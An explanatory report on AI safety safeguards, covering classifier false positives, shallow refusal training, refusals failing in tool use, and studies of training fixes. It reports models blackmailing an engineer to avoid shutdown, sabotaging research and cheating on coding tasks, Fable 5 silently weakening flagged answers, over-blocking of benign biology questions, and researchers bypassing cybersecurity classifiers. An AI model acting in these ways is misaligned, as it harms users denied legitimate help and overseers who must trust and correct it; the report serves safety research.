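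An unnamed researcher ran a more systematic test in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, using 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The blocked questions were all 15 on high-school biology, 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine. One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The filter blocked none of the 60 questions on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security.

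The test is small and undated, and it covers only one way of accessing the model. The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for ordinary traffic. The researcher emphasises that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but with 15 questions each, a difference of four could easily be chance. Still, the filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, which implies a true rate of at least 78% for similar questions, at 95% confidence. This agrees with Anthropic's statement that the filter blocked almost all biology.

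The system card's figures for needless refusals are much lower, but they measure something else.

| Figure | What it measures | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | sessions with at least one fallback | Anthropic, cited by IlSoftware.it |
| 0.03% | traffic affected by the safeguard on AI development alone | Anthropic, cited by Goldman |
| 0.01% through the API, 0.49% in the claude.ai app | benign prompts on sensitive subjects that the system refused | Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 |
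| 36% | exam questions blocked, half of them from biology, chemistry, medicine and virology | *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* |

The refusal test covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages. It counted prompts the system declined to answer, so a benign prompt that fell back to Opus 4.8 and was answered there apparently counted as a success. On this measure, Fable 5 did as well as Opus 4.8 in the app and better through the API, even though its classifiers were far stricter. None of the four figures measures the false positive rate of the biology or cybersecurity classifier on ordinary traffic.

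"False positive" can mean a harmless request that was flagged, or a request that was flagged even though the classifier's rules allow it. Anthropic uses the term in both senses. The giraffe question was clearly a false positive in the first sense but probably not in the second, because the rules at launch covered nearly all of biology. The researcher who ran the exam questions calls the biology results a misfire, but the breadth was intended, and a filter can block every biology question consistently, so the results aren't evidence that the classifier was brittle.

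The computer security result is harder to interpret. Anthropic weighted the cybersecurity classifier's training data towards long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The classifier may therefore react more to work with code and files than to exam questions, which would explain why security professionals complained even though all 15 questions passed the classifier.

### Visible and invisible safeguards

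The safeguard on AI development shows another factor in how wide a margin must be. At launch, Fable 5 deliberately gave weaker answers to requests that this safeguard flagged, without telling the user. After strong criticism from researchers, Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them. Invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. An attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until one version passes, much as in the resampling loop. Hiding the verdict makes this harder, so the filter needs less margin. But a legitimate user who triggers a hidden safeguard gets a worse answer and has no way of knowing. Anthropic concluded that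 it had made the wrong trade-off.

### The suspension and the new classifier

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred Anthropic from giving access to foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers that they had bypassed some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic considers the bypass a borderline case involving only routine defensive work.

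The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that government testers judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. It also says the new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but not how much more often.

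Anthropic trained the classifier to block the reported behaviour, so the 99% is evidence only about that behaviour, not about other ways around the filter. The added false alarms probably arose because the blocked behaviour closely resembles ordinary work. Looking for a flaw in a program is part of both attacking and debugging it. Training the classifier on many such examples labelled "block" will also raise its scores for similar requests from programmers, unless the training data contains enough benign counterparts to teach it the difference.

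Even a slight increase in the false positive rate affects many people. If 4 million of 10 million requests are routine coding, an increase of half a percentage point on those requests blocks another 20,000. The fix closed one gap in the filter but made it wrongly block more benign requests similar to those it targeted. The direct benefit was probably small, since Anthropic itself regards the newly blocked behaviour as low-risk.

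### Rewriting the rules for biology

The biology classifier changed in the opposite direction, with an update announced on August 7 that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to block and allow, and described benign uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier.

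Since the update, users can ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which was Opus 5 at the time of the update. At most about 15% of biology queries are still blocked.

The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, including justified ones, so it isn't exactly a reduction in the false positive rate. It also doesn't measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research (research with both beneficial and harmful applications), but doesn't report how often it triggers.

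That rate matters because there are two ways to get the same reduction. Take the made-up filter that catches 95% of harmful requests and blocks 36% of benign ones. Raising its threshold until it blocks 85% fewer benign requests would reduce its detection rate to 65%. A retrained filter could reach the same false positive rate and still catch 95%, but the harmful and benign means would have to be about 3.25 standard deviations apart instead of 2. Anthropic attributes the improvement to a classifier that better distinguishes benign from dual-use queries, which would be the second way. But its new rules also narrowed what the classifier was supposed to block, which reduces fallbacks even if the classifier is no better at telling requests apart.

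Anthropic removed most of the false alarms within two months of the launch. Many of them therefore came from broad rules and training data that matched those rules, rather than from a fixed limit on what such a classifier can learn.

### Fable 5.1 and access for vetted users

Anthropic chose a wide margin again for Claude Fable 5.1, which it released on September 1. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), its cybersecurity safeguards cause fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. The biology safeguards are the same as Fable 5's.

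The cybersecurity results include the detection rates missing from the biology announcement. Anthropic sampled real security-related traffic and had a language model identify the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5. In another test, its classifiers flagged essentially all of the harmful examples, and it resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. This is better evidence that a developer can reduce false alarms without giving up much protection, although the language model's labelling mistakes affect the result.

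Part of the improvement again comes from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 lets all users search for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It still blocks such searches in compiled programs because Anthropic considers them more often a sign of an attack. The safety margin therefore still blocks legitimate searches of compiled programs.

Anthropic also gives vetted biologists access to Mythos 5.1 with more permissive biology safeguards, through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and it plans similar access for security work. Vetting changes the base rate of harmful requests, and so the chance that someone asking a given question means harm. Suppose a toxicology question is 100 times as common among harmful requests as among benign ones. If 1 in 100,000 requests from the public is harmful, someone who asks this question has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of meaning harm.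 If vetting lowers the base rate to 1 in a million, the chance is about 1 in 10,000. A developer who blocks everything above 1 in 5,000 would block the question from the public but answer it for the vetted user. Biologists who haven't gone through the programme still get the weaker model for such questions.

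## Refusal training outside the conversations it was fitted to

A developer can widen the safety margin of a guard model or probe by lowering its threshold, but refusal training has no such setting. Refusal training is also applied to a model that can already write stories, give advice and carry out instructions, whereas a classifier only scores inputs for harm. In situations that the safety training didn't cover, the model may fall back on what it learned earlier.

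Most of that earlier learning comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. The developer then trains it on conversations, and refusal training is part of this stage. Suppose the developer uses reinforcement learning with a reward r(x, y) for giving reply y to input x, and a penalty of weight β for straying from the original model π₀. The best policy is then

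π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

If the original model refuses a harmful request 10% of the time, β is 0.2, and a refusal earns 1 point more than compliance, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. This raises the refusal rate to 94%. If every reply to this kind of request earned the same reward, the formula leaves the rate at 10%. In real training, however, the same weights process every input, so training on some requests also changes the replies to others. Experiments are needed to measure how far this effect spreads.

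### The first few tokens of a reply

Early evidence suggested that refusal training covers even a single reply unevenly. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. Given 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

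The researchers then made the base models begin their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to help, and the base models had learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its visible effect by changing only the first few words of a reply.

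Qi and colleagues measured how much the trained and base models' predictions differed at each position in a reply. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)), where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to the next token v. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. On harmful requests, the divergence was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

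Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards replies the model itself has written, and soon nearly all of its replies to harmful requests open with a refusal. If 999 in 1,000 do, a batch of 10,000 replies gives the model only about ten that open differently to learn from.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the persistence of the base model's preferences in later tokens to a training signal that is concentrated on early tokens and fades along the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's hidden states contain a safety signal that gets stronger as the reply gets longer but shows clearly only at the markers that open the assistant's turn. A model may therefore represent the harm quite well late in a reply, where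 training has barely changed what it writes.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It proposes training the model to assess the user's intent and reach a decision before it replies. The trained model then differs from the untrained one throughout the assessment, and differs most near the decision. As the paper acknowledges, this pattern follows from the design, so it shows that developers can change where training has its effect, but not that the resulting decisions are better.

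### From chat replies to tool calls

The gap can be wider when a model acts as an agent, which means it can call tools that, for example, transfer money or change a student's grade. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse to carry it out. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with one version in plain chat and another that supplied five tools and asked the model to use them. Fixed rules marked a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it asked for protected data or lacked a required approval.

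The table covers 384 harmful requests for each model. The last column follows arithmetically from the rates that Gupta and colleagues report.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after a chat refusal | Unsafe tool call without a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14B) | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
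| Command R (7B) | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

A refusal in chat roughly halves the chance that Llama makes an unsafe tool call on the matching request, but it makes little difference for Qwen. Command R's low rates are less reassuring because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

The versions with tools also name specific tools, so the study can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of different wording. When the deployer's instructions contained explicit safety reminders instead of a neutral description of the model's role, Gemma's rate after a chat refusal fell from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's fell only from 63% to 39%. These are fairly small open models, but *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports the same mismatch in six frontier models, including 219 cases in which the deployer's instructions contained safety reminders.

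To look for a cause in the hidden states, Gupta and colleagues found the direction in each model that best separated harmful from benign chat requests, and measured the signal along it just before the model responded. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then called no tool at all. The weakened signal therefore explains only part of the failure.

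Refusals may also fail for reasons other than missing training examples. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, suggests that tool results dilute the original request as the context grows, and that the model concentrates on reporting what the tools found. Repeating the request and the image just before the final reply restored some of the refusals without new training, which supports the dilution explanation.

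*Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested more directly whether refusals learned in chat carry over to tool calls. It trained models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the data, and measured how often they called a tool in response to harmful requests. The rate fell most in Mistral-Nemo-12B, by 61.5 percentage points, followed by Hermes-3 with 54.8 and Llama-3.1-8B with 19.6, and these models kept the benign behaviour that was tested. In the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the same training also cut benign tool calls to 80.7%. Each model was trained only once, so the results show that chat training can carry over to tool calls but don't establish when it will.

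### Why Claude 4 misbehaved

The most detailed investigation of such a failure in a commercial model is Anthropic's 2025 report, which found that models from across the industry sometimes did seriously unethical things in fictional agent scenarios. In one, the model handles a company's email, which shows that an engineer is about to shut the model down and contains evidence that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

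Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, asked why Anthropic's Claude 4 models did this. Nearly all of the models' harmlessness training had consisted of chats without tools. The researchers considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have had a harmful side effect, or the safety training might have had a coverage gap, leaving the model to fall back on behaviour learned in pretraining. They now believe the coverage gap was largely responsible.

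On this account, the scenario reads like the opening of a dramatic story, and a model without relevant safety training continues it as many science fiction stories do, with the machine fighting for its survival. To test this, the researchers changed the name of the AI in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. Safety training seems to have shaped the behaviour of a character called Claude more than the model's idea of how AIs behave in general. Even under the name Claude, the rate of misbehaviour was still high.

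They also changed what the model had learned about AIs, without adding any examples of how to behave in such scenarios. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. The stories didn't focus on blackmail or similar temptations. After the same general chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less often than one that hadn't been trained on the stories. This is what one would expect if pretraining supplies the behaviour in situations that chat training doesn't cover.

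The evidence against the two rival explanations is more uneven. In further experiments, misconduct fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received no special preparation. This counts against the explanation that the safety training was rewarding misconduct. But these runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so they provide little evidence about the side effects of training for coding or other skills. Better safety data also reduced misconduct, but that fits all three explanations, since good data could reduce misconduct whatever its cause.

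Changing the format of the safety training had a smaller effect. The original training environments mostly paired a harmful request with a short system prompt (the deployer's instructions to the model) or none. The researchers added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, but left the users' requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, and every conversation included a person. A model trained on a mixture that included the modified environments improved faster on the agent scenarios.

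*Teaching Claude Why* calls this effect substantial in its introduction and "small but significant" in its results. The second description fits better, because the experiment compared how fast the models improved during training. The experiment also changed tools and system prompts together, so the tool definitions may have caused only part of the effect. Still, the result suggests that a model behaves differently in chats and agent tasks partly because the input format differs.

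### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to repair Claude Sonnet 4. Before the repair, its rate of misconduct averaged 22% across three kinds of scenario, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Researchers first tried training the model on scenarios like those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI rejected the unethical option and trained the model on them. Although every example showed the right choice in a very similar situation, the model's rate of unethical choices on the test fell only to 15%.

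The researchers next changed the responses. They gave the model extra instructions while it generated the responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, and then deleted these instructions before training. The AI in the new transcripts made the same choice as before, but it was more likely to discuss its values and explain why the unethical option was wrong. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%.

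The third dataset was much less like the test. In it, a user faces a dilemma and asks an AI for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act with less human approval. The AI doesn't have to act and has nothing to gain. It explains the considerations and leaves the decision to the people responsible.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
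|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, AI behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, AI also gives its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improves the users' questions | not reported | 2% |
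| Advice, without the step that improves the answers | not reported | 19% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the larger set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The topic of the advice data alone can't explain this result. As the last step in producing the data, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without that step, training on the same kind of dilemma left the rate at 19%, barely below where it started.

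Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from the reasons for good behaviour than from good behaviour alone. These reasons are explanations in the visible reply, and the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning in all of this data. The experiments support the conclusion, but the responses with reasons may also have been better in other ways. Length or number of examples could matter too, though the researchers got similar results when they cut some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each.

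A demonstration is compatible with many rules. A model trained on a transcript in which an AI declines to sabotage a competitor could learn never to sabotage competitors, to be careful when emails mention a rival system, or to respect its employer's authority. These rules fit the transcript equally well but can lead to different behavior in new situations. Explaining why the AI declined makes the model much less likely to learn some of them.

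### When the test becomes the training data

Training on scenarios like the test lowered the measured rate, but according to Kutasov and colleagues it did not reduce misconduct in the company's automated audits, which cover a broader range of situations and were unlike the training data. On an older version of the audit, the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of both models trained on such scenarios.

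Suppose a model misbehaves 22% of the time in each of 100 kinds of situation, and a test covers three of them. A developer who trains on those three may bring the test rate to zero, but if the other 97 are unaffected, the average over all 100 falls only to 21.3%. The test result no longer indicates how often the model misbehaves in the other 97 kinds, and a developer who still relies on it will believe that the problem is solved. Writing new scenarios of the same three kinds wouldn't reveal the remaining misbehavior, so this is more than the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

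If the developer instead trains on something quite different and the test rate falls to zero, the test keeps much of its value, because the improvement had to carry over from the training data to the test. That makes it more likely that the improvement also carried over to some of the other 97 kinds. Kutasov and colleagues therefore prefer the advice data even when both datasets give the same test result. They accept direct training for narrow faults, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak, where the test covers nearly all of the fault.

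Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them, scored 0% on the agent scenarios. But in situations far from Sonnet 4.5's training data, it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models.

This is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the released models differ in size and in many other parts of their training. But it does show that models with near-perfect scores on the same test can behave quite differently elsewhere.

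It is hard to specify how different the training data should be from the test. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* points out that "out-of-distribution" covers a wide range, using the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of a familiar design is only slightly outside the training data, while a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far outside it. The advice data and the blackmail test differ in who faces the dilemma, whether the AI can act, and what it has to lose. But both involve ethical conflict, and both are based on the same company's idea of good behaviour.

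### Teaching the principles before the examples

If a model falls back on pretraining where its safety training has gaps, a developer can also try to change what it falls back on. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, styled as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit persisted after later reinforcement learning, at least in environments aimed at harmlessness.

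Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied this approach on publicly available models. A model spec, like a constitution, describes how the developer wants the model to behave. Midtraining here is an extra stage between pretraining and training on conversations, in which the model reads many synthetic documents that discuss the spec. The model then trains on examples of the desired behaviour.

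A toy experiment by Li and colleagues shows how training a model on documents can affect what it learns from later training on chats. They wrote two specs that recommended the same cheeses, one because they were affordable and the other because they were American. They trained two copies of a Llama base model on documents about the specs, one spec per copy, and then trained both on identical chats expressing the cheese preferences. The affordability model's answers about art, transport and fashion favoured affordable things, while the other model's answers to political questions favoured pro-American positions. The chats were compatible with both values, and the documents determined which one each model learned from them.

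The researchers then wrote a spec about self-preservation and the temptation to let ends justify means. They midtrained Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B on it, trained them on simple conversations without tools, and tested them in agent scenarios like those used on Claude. The average misconduct rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning but no midtraining left the rates at 48% and 14%.

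The advantage of midtraining shrank with more data. When the researchers increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to as many as 80,000, conversations with reasoning brought Qwen3-32B close to zero misconduct even without midtraining. Misconduct was then too low under both methods for the test to show whether midtraining still helped.

Li and colleagues also compared three specs with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another added explanations of the values behind them, and the third added many detailed subrules. Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct, but explanations did more than subrules to prevent models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

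### How easily later training overrides midtraining

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), an outside group, reported less encouraging results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a setting where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that gives priority to, for instance, qualified crews with fewer recent jobs. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 example assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter favored.

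When the researchers tested cases in which the two differed, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, which agrees with the cheese experiment. After they replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the AI violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

This 2% of the examples could have such a large effect because the other 98% fitted both motives. The only examples that distinguished between the motives favoured the lowest price. A developer's real training data may well contain a similar imbalance, for instance if most tasks reward both honesty and success but a few reward success through cheating.

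The change was barely noticeable in conversation. The two versions of the model knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it at similar rates when asked, so an evaluation that only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

Midtraining also did only a little to extend good behaviour to rules without examples. The researchers left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the example assignments but still described them in the midtraining documents. Midtraining raised compliance with those clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both gains shrank when the researchers also removed demonstrations of the two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions. This is discouraging because developers can't write demonstrations for situations they can't foresee.

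Baines and colleagues mostly ran each condition once, in a simple invented setting, and say that AI companies may have better methods. The other work they review also has mixed results. They cite a March 2026 study from OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues, in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear once a model was trained to reason. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of their midtraining persisted, but their reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness and so pushed in the same direction. One plausible reading of all these results is that midtraining helps determine how a model behaves in cases that later examples leave open, but later examples override it when they contradict it.

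*Broadening the training set for alignment* anticipates this problem and recommends training models on rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to help a user remove the model from its developer's control. It warns that this training could create false confidence if it conflicts with what the rest of the training rewards.

### Rewarding general traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI chose fifteen traits to train for, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They generated difficult conversations in twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering, each with its own criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of one model's training. A comparison model received ordinary training in place of that 5%.

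The model with the trait training did better on 44 (83%) of 53 evaluations that other researchers or teams had built for other purposes. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

In a stricter test, the trait training covered only health conversations. The resulting model did better on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and 14 of these gains were significant. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although the health conversations contained no such tasks. This limits how literally one should take the coverage explanation. Training seems to need to cover the relevant trait, but not necessarily every topic where the trait matters.

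The reward was essential. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, scores did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they examined. Similarly, the dilemmas in the advice data did little good without carefully revised answers.

More frequent refusals explain some of the improvement but not most of it. On the alignment evaluations, the trained model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. In cases where neither model refused, the trained one still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. In ordinary conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which would mean 12,000 more refusals per million conversations. A wider safety margin has a similar kind of drawback.

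### Company tests and fictional scenarios

Anthropic and OpenAI ran the largest of these studies on their own models, and both companies benefit if their safety training appears to work. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 because they lack its base model, its training environments and the internal audits. *Model Spec Midtraining* is easier to check because it uses public models and comes with code. Baines and colleagues reproduced the basic effect, that midtraining can determine which of two readings a model learns from ambiguous examples, but found weaknesses when they varied the conditions.

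Claude also helped produce much of the evidence about Claude. It wrote the test-like scenarios, the advice and the revisions, and Anthropic's constitution defined what counted as a good answer. A gap in the constitution could affect the training data and the evaluation in the same way. The OpenAI study is less exposed to this problem because many of its 53 evaluations came from outside OpenAI.

The agent scenarios are fictional, and each contains an unusual amount of temptation. They are better suited to comparing versions of a model than to estimating real-world rates, so a misconduct rate of 22% doesn't show how often Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Even in such comparisons, a model might behave well because it recognises a test, and training on scenarios of the same style could teach it to recognise them. Kutasov and colleagues used models that Anthropic had pretrained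 before it published the blackmail scenario, so the pretraining data couldn't have included it, but the models could still have recognised that the situation was contrived.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at 16 evaluations based on real user traffic, where inputs look less like a test. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain was 3.6 percentage points. The overall average implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations. Some of that difference may reflect easier cases or less room for improvement in real traffic, and some may come from models behaving better when the input looks like a test.

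## Adversarial training: what searching for failures buys

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that a model currently gets wrong and train it on them with the correct labels. They can then repeat the search on the retrained model. Refusal training, by contrast, uses examples that its designers thought of. Researchers first developed adversarial training for image classifiers and later applied it to text filters.

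### The worst case as a training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, the penalty that a classifier with parameters θ receives on an input x with correct label y. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training solves

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

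where E is the average over examples and S is the set of changes δ that an attacker may make. The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the most damaging allowed change. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the changed inputs. In the image experiments, S allowed a small change to every colour value. If the worst-case loss for an image is low enough, no change in S can make the classifier get it wrong.

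For a linear classifier with the score w·x + b, the inner maximum has an exact solution. If the attacker can change each value by up to ε, the worst change moves the score towards the wrong class by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). In the earlier example of 10,000 faintly informative pixels, the average separates the classes almost perfectly, but a change of 0.02 per pixel reverses the classification. We can add one pixel that is on average 0.2 brighter than mid-grey in one class and 0.2 darker in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On its own, this pixel gives the right answer for 84% of ordinary images, and for 82% if the attacker shifts it by 0.02. A classifier trained in the ordinary way would rely on the average and get almost every ordinary image right but almost every attacked one wrong. An adversarially trained classifier would rely on the single pixel, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary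 images by 16 points but gives it 82% accuracy under attack.

Neural networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached very similar losses. This suggests that other gradient-based searches would not find much worse changes, but it doesn't rule out a few isolated ones. Their best classifier of handwritten digits had a robust accuracy (the share of images it still gets right under attack) of over 89%, and their best on CIFAR-10 reached 46%. Robust classifiers also needed larger networks than ordinary classifiers did.

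### Why "all harmful text" can't serve as the set

Changes outside S don't affect the objective, so a classifier can have a perfect worst-case loss and still fail on them. If S is defined by distance, it can also include changes that alter the correct label. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a small human study that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original labels. Training on these images with their original labels teaches the classifier wrong answers.

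For a text filter, S should contain every change that leaves the correct label the same. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) that a safety policy lets a developer judge a single change, but gives no efficient way to explore all possible changes in advance. A program that could decide whether any possible text is harmful would already be a perfect filter, so there would be no need to train one.

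Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers therefore often let a language model judge harm, and the judge's mistakes become part of the definition. There is also no natural limit on how much a text attack may change the input. An attack on an image has to stay close to the original, because a classifier that changes its answer when a cat is replaced with a dog hasn't made an error. But a chat model should never produce harmful output, whatever the input, so any text may be an attack. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens.

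In practice, developers replace the maximum over S with the worst cases that a particular search finds. The effect of the training then depends on how well that search covers the failures that matter.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on unrestricted text in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Redwood built a filter for a language model that reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth. The filter should block any fourth sentence that introduces a physical injury. Injury stood in for a catastrophe because people without special training can recognise it. The filter had 304 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

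The researchers trained a first filter on 166,210 labelled texts and attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote injurious texts that the filter accepted as safe. A language model then paraphrased these texts, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the filter still accepted. In the last round, contractors rewrote texts with a software tool that helped them lower the filter's score. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 texts to the training data. After each round, the researchers trained a new filter on everything collected so far, minus enough ordinary texts to keep the total the same.

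Labellers judged only 46% of the first-round texts and 21% of the paraphrases to be injurious. Even people looking for injurious texts often seem to have produced ones that others considered harmless.

For each filter, Ziegler and colleagues chose the lowest threshold that didn't clearly reduce the quality of the stories. At these thresholds, the filters blocked any sentence they gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. The table gives the results on 100,033 new texts, of which 2,447 were injurious. Quality is the share of comparisons that filtered sentences won against unfiltered ones, with ties counted as half a win, so 50% means no loss of quality.

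| Training data | Injurious texts missed | Benign texts flagged | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts only | 2 | 25.5% | 49.3% |
| With handwritten failures | 3 | 27.0% | 49.6% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| With tool-assisted rewrites as well | 2 | 24.5% | 49.4% |

The final filter missed only 0.08% of the injurious texts, but so did the first one, before any adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to the strict thresholds, which create a very wide safety margin. The margin does little harm here because the system can write another sentence when the filter blocks one, but a chat service can't replace a user's question in the same way.

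### What two misses in 2,447 certify

Two misses are too few to determine the true miss rate precisely. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which two or fewer misses would occur only 2.5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the number of misses in 2,447 injurious texts approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = 2,447p, so the upper end solves

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2) = 0.025.

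The solution is λ ≈ 7.2, so p is about 0.3%. The lower end, calculated the same way, is about 0.01%. The true miss rate could therefore be more than three times the measured rate.

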